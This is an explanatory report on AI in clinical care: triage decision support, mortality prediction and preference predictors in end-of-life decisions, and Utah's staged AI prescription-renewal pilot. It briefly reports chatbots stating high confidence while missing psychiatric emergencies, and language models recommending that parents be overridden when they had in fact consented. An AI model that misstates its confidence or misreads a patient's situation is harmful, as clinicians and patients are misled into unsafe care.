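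Software that passes a case to a nurse only when a chatbot reports low confidence can miss emergencies. It would have caught none of the 23 missed emergencies in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in every one. Reported confidence may be more useful in some newer models. *ELICITED* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they rated a level 1 or 2 patient as level 4 or 5. A hospital that wants to rely on reported confidence has to test it on the exact model it will use, and again after each update.

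### AI beside the triage nurse

A consumer chatbot has only what the patient types, whereas hospital triage tools use measured vital signs and a nurse is looking at the patient. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which three emergency departments in a US health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate three risks: death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the risk of the first two is high, it recommends triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission.

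The AI's recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation of which facts influenced it. The nurse assigns the triage level and may ignore the advice. But the nurse sees the AI's level while choosing one, so the decision is primed, much like that of a physician who reads a model's diagnosis before making their own.

At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, Mednition's tool KATE instead analyses what the nurse has entered and alerts the nurse if another triage level might fit better, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*. In a third arrangement, from the small Riyadh study *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), physicians and ChatGPT each scored 138 patients.

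| Tool | When the AI's level appears | What happens on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool studied by Levin and colleagues | While the nurse is choosing a level | The nurse's choice stands |
| KATE | After the nurse has entered the data, if another level may fit better | The nurse reconsiders after an alert |
| ChatGPT in Riyadh | After the physician's score | A senior consultant decides |

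The Riyadh arrangement is the most careful way to handle a disagreement, but it works only when a consultant is free. The study also left out patients who needed immediate resuscitation, whom staff would have treated without waiting for a consultant.

### Effects on waiting and missed illness

Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before and after each department adopted the tool, covering 170,723 visits. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and after adjusting for other changes, they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without extra staff or space. Some of the researchers work for the vendor, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed between 2021 and 2023.

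Most of the change came from rating patients as less urgent. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and many of these patients could go to a fast-track area. By subtraction, the share at levels 1 and 2 fell from 27.3% to 24.9%, although the number of such patients hardly changed. The tool may have corrected over-cautious ratings by nurses, or some sick patients may have been rated less urgent than they should have been. The economic study measures time and money, so it can't show which explanation is right.

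Inspira Health in New Jersey measured missed illness more directly. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign* reported that Inspira's under-triage rate for high-risk patients was 51.1% before it introduced KATE in 2024 and fell afterwards. These are Inspira's own figures. If the software's estimate also determines who counts as high-risk, the rate will fall whenever nurses follow the alerts, whether or not the alerts are right. A better measure would be how many patients rated level 3 or less urgent went to intensive care or died within a day.

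In the largest recent randomized study, Boğa assigned 18,000 adults at an Istanbul hospital to triage by nurses using the ESI, the Manchester system or Infermedica, an AI tool that asks follow-up questions and suggests an urgency category. Boğa reported that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester (confidence interval 53% to 68%), and that complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

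This result is hard to believe. An interval that narrow would require roughly 500 deaths within about three weeks among the 12,000 patients in those two groups. Yet the study had excluded everyone who arrived unstable or needed immediate life-saving care, and a change in triage method is unlikely to prevent so many deaths among the remaining patients. Boğa says the study can't firmly establish cause and effect. Because the study left out the sickest patients, it also can't show whether the AI would have recognised them.

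### How US law treats decisions that leave no time for review

The statute that exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device is the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out its four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory devices or body sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
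- It supports or advises a health professional, a term that includes nurses.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

A triage tool that reads one set of vital signs may meet the first criterion, because the FDA generally doesn't count separate, routine measurements as a signal pattern. A tool that interprets a heart tracing fails it. Most triage tools will have more trouble with the fourth criterion. The tool that Levin and colleagues studied shows the nurse which facts raised the risk. The nurse can confirm that the heart rate is correct, but it is harder to judge whether the software gave it the right weight. The FDA wants vendors to supply a summary of how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to CITI Program, but a nurse has no time to read it while triaging a patient.

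In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded time-critical software under the third criterion. The January 2026 revision moved this exclusion to the fourth criterion, and Covington judges that the agency's overall approach is unchanged. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* rejects some readers' view that the deletion from the third criterion relaxed the rules. It quotes an FDA example of software that remains a device because it predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. If a 24-hour forecast can count as time-critical, a tool that sorts patients on arrival probably does too.

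Software regulated as a device can still be sold, but the FDA can demand evidence about it before hospitals can buy it, so some of the checking happens before the patient arrives. That makes sense when the nurse has no time to check, although a tool that performs well on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. The guidance isn't binding, and the exemption covers only software for professionals, so ChatGPT Health doesn't qualify. Whether a consumer product is a device at all depends on its intended use, which is one reason OpenAI's disclaimer matters.

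### The EU's high-risk rules

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems and systems that prioritise ambulance dispatch as high-risk. Under Article 14, vendors must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority.

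These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in Annex III, as the National Law Review reported. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Triage software can fall into both groups, so a hospital should ask its vendor which date the vendor is working to. Hospitals must already take measures to build their staff's understanding of the AI they use.

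The Act lets the nurse override the software but does not set a minimum time for the decision. A nurse with three minutes per patient can reverse a rating with one click and still have no good way to know when to do so.

### A ban on AI-only triage and the cost of waiting

In AI-only triage, software sets a patient's level and no nurse or physician sees the patient until their turn comes. KHI's template forbids this without specific approval. There is a good argument for a firmer ban. In most of the cases in this report, someone handles the AI's output before it reaches the patient, as when a nurse checks the drug at the bedside. But an under-triaged patient stays in the waiting room because the software found nothing urgent, so the error keeps them from the clinician most likely to notice it. A nurse can also see that someone is grey and sweating, which the patient may not think to type.

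The argument against a ban is that patients may otherwise wait an hour for triage. If no nurse is free, patients wait in order of arrival, and a person having a heart attack may be tenth in line. In low- and middle-income countries, conventional triage already underestimates the urgency of up to 25% to 30% of patients, according to *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment*, and staff shortages are worse there. Patients die from delays in richer countries too. TechTarget cites a study that linked peak crowding to a rise of more than 5% in the risk of death.

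None of the studies above compared AI-only triage with a long wait for a nurse, which is the comparison a short-staffed hospital needs. But a hospital can avoid choosing between the two by letting software decide who sees the triage nurse first, but never who can go without seeing one. A patient who reports crushing chest pain at a check-in screen moves to the front. Everyone else stays in the usual order, though a few wait longer because an urgent patient has moved ahead of them.

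### Software that may raise urgency but not lower it

The same rule can apply after the nurse has set a level. In a raise-only design, the patient gets the more urgent of the two ratings. If the nurse chooses level 3 and the AI suggests 2, the patient is treated as level 2 until a clinician reassesses them. The patient stays at level 3 if the AI suggests 4. A wrong AI rating can therefore cause over-triage, but it can't lower the urgency the nurse assigned.

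*Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a working system close to this. A language model extracts symptoms and context from a message, such as a fever and the baby's age, and fixed rules decide whether the message is an emergency. The developers tuned the system to miss as few emergencies as possible. Nurses can see which messages it flagged and override mistakes. Each decision traces back to a specific rule, so nurses can see why the system flagged a message and review it much more quickly than if they had only a score.

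Extra alarms make the fast queue longer. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients are urgent. A nurse working alone catches eight of them and also rates nine of the other 90 as urgent, which puts 17 patients in the fast queue. An AI is added that also catches eight of the 10 but flags 18 of the other 90. If its mistakes are independent of the nurse's, the two together catch an average of 9.6 urgent patients, and the fast queue grows to about 35. The hospital finds 1.6 more urgent patients, but the queue they share is twice as long. With a fixed number of beds, moving one patient up pushes another back, so under a raise-only rule a patient can keep the same rating and still wait longer.

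Somebody therefore has to lower ratings as well. England's urgent-care telephone service divides the work this way without AI: call handlers who aren't clinicians make the first assessment with cautious software, and clinicians then reclassify many callers. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* found that the first step alone would refer too many people to ambulances and emergency departments. It also found a small risk of under-triage in the second step, particularly for young children and for callers with abdominal pain, high temperature or breathing problems. A hospital could ask for a second look before anyone lowers the rating of a patient in these groups.

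A raise-only rule would also give up much of the time saved in Levin's study, because those savings came largely with more patients being assigned to levels 4 and 5. A hospital that wants those savings can let the AI propose a lower level and require the nurse to check specific facts before confirming it. For the asthma patient, these would be his breathing rate, his oxygen level and whether he can finish a sentence. The screen shouldn't fill in the lower level in advance, because accepting it would then take less effort than checking.

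Both designs depend on nurses assessing patients as carefully as before. A nurse who expects the software to catch sick patients could relax, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot seem to have done. Having the nurse enter a triage level before the AI's appears reduces this risk and adds almost no time. The hospital can then compare the two ratings for patients who deteriorated in the waiting room to see whether the nurse, the software or both underestimated their urgency.

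## Predictions of death and of patients' wishes in end-of-life care

Some errors in end-of-life care are never discovered. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the team stops treatment because of it, the patient dies and the prediction looks right. By contrast, when triage software underrates a patient's urgency, the patient may get visibly worse, and staff can learn from the mistake.

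A ban on "AI in end-of-life care" would cover three uses with very different risks. Software can predict who may die soon, so that a clinician talks with them in time. It can predict what a patient who can no longer decide would have wanted. It can also recommend that the team withhold or stop treatment. Reviewers can check part of each output against the chart, including any advance directive, a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they couldn't decide:

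| AI output | What a reviewer can check | What no record can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of dying within six months | Whether the software used the right diagnosis and test results | Whether this patient will die |
| An incapacitated patient's likely choice | The advance directive, if there is one | What the patient would choose now |
| Advice to stop treatment | The diagnosis, test results and directive | Whether the patient would find the remaining life worth living |

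### Reminders to talk with cancer patients

Predicting death is the most studied use of machine learning in care for the seriously ill, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. Physicians already make such predictions informally, for example by asking themselves the "surprise question" of whether they would be surprised if the patient were not alive in 12 months (Maryland Today, *AI Can Aid in End-of-Life Care Decisions, But Can’t Replace Human Teams*). Their predictions are often too optimistic. Cancer physicians identify in advance fewer than half of the patients who die within 6 to 12 months, according to research cited by Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*.

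That paper reports a randomised trial at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. The researchers wanted more patients to have a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about what the patient understands of the illness and what matters most to them. An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email that compared their number of conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week. These were the patients with the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of the visit, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient or the patient had already had one in the past two months.

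The clinics started using the prompts at randomly assigned times. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, later reported the results at 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients:

| Measure | Usual care | With prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits by high-risk patients with a conversation, first 16 weeks | 3.6% | 15.2% |
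| Visits by high-risk patients with a conversation, 40 weeks | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| All visits with a conversation, 40 weeks | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The rise in conversations is convincing, although more than 86% of visits by high-risk patients still didn't include one. The fall in late cancer treatment is less certain because the estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment and only 24 patients in the usual-care group had received late treatment. The adjusted odds of receiving it were 75% lower with the prompts, but the odds calculated from the raw percentages were only about 30% lower. The other end-of-life outcomes didn't change significantly, and the researchers didn't measure patients'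 mood or quality of life.

The trial also can't isolate the predictions' effect, because clinicians received them together with reminders and comparisons with their peers. Conversations rose from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits even among patients whom the algorithm hadn't rated as high-risk. Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that the increase came mainly from a few physicians who embraced the programme. Others doubted that the algorithm had picked the right patients.

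The protocol *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a later trial that compares usual care with prompts to clinicians, to patients or to both. The trial involves 166 clinicians and about 5,500 high-risk patients. Prompting the patient could help when the physician avoids the subject.

### Why a prompt is safer than a decision

Of the 2,261 patients in the Penn trial whom the algorithm rated as high-risk, 35.2% had died by the end of follow-up and 1,466 were still alive. That many false alarms is acceptable for a reminder, because a serious illness conversation is appropriate at any stage of cancer, and a false alarm takes some time and may cause some distress. A hospital that used the same rating to stop chemotherapy would have withdrawn treatment from many people with months or years to live. The algorithm also failed to flag 44%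 of the patients who died.

The Penn researchers acknowledge that an algorithm should not define what counts as end-of-life care or what outcome a patient should want, according to Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute.

A prediction of death can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients in intensive care will die, but 20 of them would survive with full treatment. If their physicians keep treating them all, 80 die and the hospital learns that the model was wrong about 20. If the physicians withdraw treatment from everyone, all 100 die and the model appears perfect. If the vendor then retrains the model on these records, it will predict an even higher risk of death for similar patients, and the next team will have seemingly stronger evidence for withdrawing treatment.

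A hospital can reduce this problem by testing a model silently, before anyone treating the patients sees its predictions. The Penn algorithm ran this way during the usual-care periods. Silent testing doesn't eliminate the problem, because physicians sometimes stop treatment out of their own pessimism, and a model trained on the resulting deaths will reproduce that pessimism. The Penn figures on late cancer drugs cover only patients who died, so they can't rule out a milder version of the same effect, in which forgoing treatment shortened some patients' lives.

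The safest arrangement is to send the prediction only to the clinician who would hold the conversation, and to keep it off the screens staff use when deciding on intensive care or resuscitation. The wording also matters. Penn's list described its patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, which prompts the clinician to have one without suggesting that the patient is beyond help.

AI may soon hold some end-of-life conversations itself. Northeastern University's *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* (2026) reports research which found that language models might be able to stand in for clinicians. In the Penn trial, a clinician who thought the algorithm was wrong could skip the conversation or change its tone. A hospital that used a voice assistant would lose that check unless a clinician first confirmed that the patient should have the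 conversation.

### How often surrogates judge wrongly

According to *I Wish I Knew*, most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and very few of the patients can take part in that decision. A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. In many countries the surrogate has to apply substituted judgement, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains as making the choice the patient would have made in the present circumstances if they were able to, even if the surrogate would prefer another.

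Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate has predicted their wishes correctly, so they test surrogates on hypothetical cases. Patients say whether they would want a ventilator, for example, after a stroke that left them in a coma, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* gives a median agreement of 71% for scenarios involving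 dementia and similar conditions.

These figures may overstate how well surrogates know the patient. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in a given scenario, someone who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the individual patients. This may be why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* can describe surrogates as no more reliable than chance, even though 68% is higher than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

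Surrogates' own values are one source of error. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises an October study in which nearly 6,000 people considered an unconscious 85-year-old and said what the surrogate should choose. They favoured life-sustaining treatment for 39.8% of patients with normal cognition and 21.5% of those with dementia. Even when the patient had left a directive asking for treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. Participants who would want such treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it. They read short invented cases, so the study can't show how they would decide for their own family.

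### Predicting wishes from personal data

The patient preference predictor is a proposed statistical tool for estimating what an incapacitated patient would want. Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the idea in 2014, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their characteristics (such as age, sex, religion and education), their values, and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. When a patient could no longer decide, the software would compare the patient's characteristics with the survey data and estimate the chance that the patient would want a treatment such as a feeding tube.

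Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a predictor based on a language model. Developers would train the model further on material from the individual patient, such as social media posts. Staff could then describe the medical situation and ask what the patient would probably choose. Their later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, compares the resulting model to a "digital psychological twin".

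In October 2025, experts told Ars Technica that no hospital had deployed such an "AI surrogate". The article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, reported that Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, was taking the first steps towards a pilot. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether these systems improve decisions for real patients.

*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using a predictor. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's likely choice. A major theme was that the surrogate should determine how the decision is made. Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

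### Objections and replies

A common objection is that a prediction from population data doesn't respect the patient's autonomy. If a model predicts that a man would refuse dialysis because most men of his age and religion would, his own reasons play no part. The personalised predictor (P4) is meant to answer this by using his own words, but *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that this doesn't rescue the idea. P4s do face a difficulty, because his family can read anything he wrote clearly about dialysis, and it's doubtful that a model can infer much about dialysis if he wrote only about football and politics.

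A model may still be useful when a patient has left thousands of relevant but scattered remarks that no relative has time to read. It could find the remarks and show them to the family, who could judge them in context and check each quotation against the original. That would be more useful than a percentage estimating how likely the patient would be to want a treatment.

Consent is a separate problem. People who post online rarely expect anyone to use their posts to decide whether they live. Patients in earlier research strongly supported preference predictors, according to the surrogate interview study, but general support isn't permission to use a particular person's messages. A hospital could ask patients for consent while they are well, let them choose which material to include, and let them correct the model's predictions. However, someone willing to do all this could also write an advance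 directive, and a predictor would be most useful for people who never planned ahead.

A model that accurately reproduces someone's past opinions may still be wrong about what they would want now. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* gives the example of a person whose posts say they would rather be dead than live with a spinal cord injury. Many people with such injuries find that life is better than they had expected, and a model that faithfully reproduced the posts would repeat the person's mistaken expectation. Some people report a better quality of life a year after a devastating injury than before it, according to an interview published by Harvard University (2025).

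*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* responds that this weakness applies to any prediction, human or machine, and cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences in unpredictable ways. This is a fair objection to relying on surrogates alone. But a daughter who sees her father adapting to his illness can revise her view of what he would want, while the predictions of a model trained on his old messages won't reflect the change.

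Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, warns that AI surrogates could reproduce existing racial gaps in do-not-resuscitate orders. But software may also help people whom clinicians overlook. In the Penn trial, conversations with patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, rose from 0.9% of visits to 5.2%, a larger effect than for other patients. This is welcome if the conversations lead to care that patients want, but it would be worrying if poorer patients were pressured to accept less treatment, especially since hospitals and insurers can save money when treatment stops. Auditing a preference predictor for bias is difficult because nobody knows what the incapacitated patients wanted. Researchers would have to test it on people who can still answer and compare the errors between groups.

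Supporters hope that a predictor would ease the burden on surrogates, who may agonise over having sole responsibility, but it could also add to that burden. Bioethics Today describes a hypothetical family who don't believe that dialysis would help their relative, while the algorithm suggests using it. They would then have to overrule what looks like the patient's own wish. If they followed a wrong prediction, it would be hard to say who was responsible for the result. Keeping the surrogate in charge makes them formally responsible, but a grieving relative can't be expected to know when a language model is unreliable.

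The team that proposed the personalised predictor accepts that some of these criticisms have weight but argues that they don't justify abandoning the predictor's development. That seems reasonable for research with volunteers, but the case for using a predictor in patient care is much weaker until researchers show that it predicts individual patients' wishes better than surrogates do, particularly when those wishes are unusual.

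### When the chart doesn't hold the answer

Suppose a 74-year-old man is on a ventilator after a stroke. He will probably wake up but may never speak or live at home again. In his advance directive, he refused a ventilator if he were permanently unconscious, which doesn't cover his situation. His chart contains an order for full treatment, but a physician entered it when he arrived, without being able to ask him. His daughter remembers him saying that he would hate to live in a nursing home. A personalised predictor gives an 80% chance that he would refuse further treatment.

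A reviewer can confirm the directive's contents and who entered the order, but has no document to check the 80% against. Even if the predictor's percentages are accurate on average, 20 out of every 100 patients with this result would want to continue treatment, and the reviewer can't tell from the chart whether this man is one of them.

His situation is common. Most people don't leave an advance directive, and existing directives often don't address the decision at hand, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) notes that staff can also have trouble finding and applying directives. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their charts only 30.2% of the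 time. A physician who checked an AI recommendation against those orders could easily confirm a wrong one.

AI can still help when there is a source document. It could search old records for a directive, show the physician the original page, and warn the team if an order contradicts it. The Penn prompts may also help, since a conversation held while the patient can still speak leaves a written record, and the surrogate then doesn't have to rely on memory. The evidence that conversations make surrogates more accurate is mixed. The large review found no significant benefit, but in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted the patient's wishes better after listening to the patient discuss their values with a researcher.

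### What current rules forbid

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that "certain decisions must never be delegated", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* quoted him as adding that decisions affecting human life "must always remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight". His examples were military target lists and border databases rather than hospitals.

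Avvenire's *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* (2026), a commentary in an Italian Catholic newspaper, applied the speech to medicine a few days later. It warns of algorithms that would use patients' vital signs, medical histories and life stories to decide who has care withdrawn, who is euthanized or who receives palliative care. This is the newspaper's interpretation, though it fits the Pope's general principle.

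The two parts of the Pope's statement would lead to different hospital rules. "Never be delegated" would bar software from ever making the decision. A requirement for human oversight could still allow software to recommend switching off a ventilator, as long as a physician made the decision. But "informed" requires more than a signature, because the physician must be able to tell whether the recommendation is sound.

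Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* also argues for "ethical redlines", meaning decisions that must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes. This conflicts with the American Medical Association's October framework, which allows AI to gain clinical authority if the evidence supports it. Better test results could justify giving software more control over routine prescriptions, but not letting it decide when a life is no longer worth prolonging, because that decision depends on the patient's values as well as the accuracy of the forecast.

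None of the five hospital policies compared earlier has a rule specific to end-of-life care. Under KHI's template, a physician could still accept an AI's recommendation to stop treatment. A hospital that wants to prevent this has to ban AI from making such recommendations.

A recommendation to stop treatment combines an uncertain forecast with a judgement about the patient's values, and the physician sees only the conclusion. Physicians often accept wrong advice even about diagnoses, which they can check with further tests. Language models may also miss what is unusual about a case. SciTechDaily's *This One Twist Was Enough to Fool ChatGPT* describes a Mount Sinai study based on a well-known dilemma in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had agreed, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. Newer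 models may do better on that test, but dying patients' circumstances and wishes vary more than any set of test cases can cover.

The main argument against a ban is that people make these decisions inconsistently. Two similar patients may get different treatment because they have different physicians or relatives, while an AI could apply the same standard to both. But patients with the same illness may want opposite things, so treating them alike could be a mistake. Hospitals can address some of the inconsistency by having software find advance directives and point out conflicting orders, without letting it recommend when to stop treatment.

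### Family meetings, second physicians and ethics consultation

For the man on the ventilator, the team should first find out whether he can take part in the decision, perhaps after reducing his sedation. If he can't, the physician should meet with his legal surrogate and others who know him well, and ask them what he has said and what he cares about before mentioning any AI prediction. Otherwise the prediction may prime them to remember mainly what fits it.

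A second physician can then assess his chances of recovery. The check is independent only if this physician examines him and records a forecast before seeing the first physician's opinion or any AI score. If the two physicians disagree, or both are unsure, the team can agree with the family to continue treatment for a set period, such as a week, and then see whether he has improved. This gives them new evidence specific to him, which neither a mortality model nor a preference predictor can provide.

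If the family and the team still disagree, or relatives disagree among themselves, they can ask for an ethics consultation. Someone trained in clinical ethics, or a committee, hears each side, clarifies who has the legal right to decide and looks for an option everyone can accept. The consultant and the family should both know if an AI prediction influenced anyone. The chart should record what the relatives said about the man's wishes, who made the decision and why, so that anyone reviewing the decision later can see more than a score.

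These steps can take days, but a patient whose heart has stopped needs treatment within minutes. Unless staff know of a valid refusal, they should usually start treatment, because they can stop a ventilator later but can't reverse a death.

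## Utah's AI prescription renewals: excluded drugs and review in stages

In Utah, an AI system built by Doctronic, a telehealth company, handles some prescription renewals under a plan that reduces physicians' checks in stages. The state has published the list of drugs the AI may renew and the schedule for reducing review, though this isn't a hospital programme.

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) explains. In 2024 Utah's legislature let a new state office suspend particular rules for companies testing AI, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Doctronic's terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and can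 be extended once, by up to a year. The state promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice if Doctronic keeps to the terms, but patients can still sue over an injury.

Renewals began in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) and said it would track safety, cost and whether patients take their medicines more reliably.

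### From request to pharmacy

Under the agreement, the patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a national network with records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.

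If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose. It must send the request to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, the information conflicts or the case is complex. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

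The label and the dispensing record document the drug and its dose. For most other questions, the AI has only what the patient reports.

### The list of permitted drugs

The AI may renew only the 192 drugs on a list attached to the agreement. This is safer than a list of banned drugs, because a new drug stays out until someone adds it. The agreement itself excludes controlled substances, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) names three other excluded groups. The list matches most of these exclusions:

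| Excluded group | What the list of permitted drugs shows |
| --- | --- |
| Controlled substances | No opioids or stimulants for ADHD |
| Injectables | No insulin |
| Short courses of antibiotics | No antibiotics |
| Drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring | No warfarin or lithium, but metformin, statins and levothyroxine are included |

The last exclusion is narrower than it sounds and seems to cover only drugs that need the closest monitoring. In the same memorandum, the office says kidney tests are relevant for patients taking metformin and liver tests for those taking statins. Physicians also use regular blood tests to set the dose of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone.

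The agreement doesn't exclude minors. It covers any Utah resident with a verified prescription, and the list includes drugs that children often take, such as albuterol and fluoride. The identity check may keep most children out, but an AI that can't change a dose is poorly suited to a growing child, whose old dose may now be too low. A later Utah pilot, run by August AI, covers only stable adults, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

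### Tighter rules proposed in May 2026

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly questioned several drugs on the list. On 6 May 2026 the office responded in its memorandum with these proposals:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
| --- | --- |
| Flecainide and other antiarrhythmics (drugs for irregular heartbeat) | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each renewal, and send any "yes" to a physician. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and reviews twice a year after that |
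| Steroids such as prednisone | No autonomous renewal of short courses. For long-term prednisone, a physician visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days |

The steroid rule is a conditional prohibition. It makes sense because a short course of steroids is supposed to end, so a request for more may mean that the illness has come back or the diagnosis was wrong.

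The bleeding questions are useful, but they depend on what patients notice, and a slow bleed in the gut may cause no obvious symptoms. The laboratory requirement would give the AI firmer evidence to check. The proposal doesn't name ticagrelor, another drug on the list that can cause serious bleeding. Doctronic should ask patients taking it the same questions.

The state later told the medical board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that it had removed one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two were removed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* counts 191 drugs, which is consistent with one removal. The slides don't name the drug, but flecainide is the most likely candidate because it is the only one the office named when proposing removals.

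### How physician review shrinks

The pilot has three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement's wording is "the first 250 patients", with no separate count for each class. The drug list has nine classes, so Politico's version would require physicians to review at least 2,250 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal in that phase.

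Once the review moves to after the renewal, a physician who finds a problem can stop the treatment but may be too late to prevent the first doses. In phase three, physicians never see most renewals. If 2 of 1,000 renewals in a month contained a serious error, a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time.

The agreement also protects clinicians from discipline merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if they rely on the system and have no direct contact with the patient. In phases two and three, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a physician who did not check it before release.

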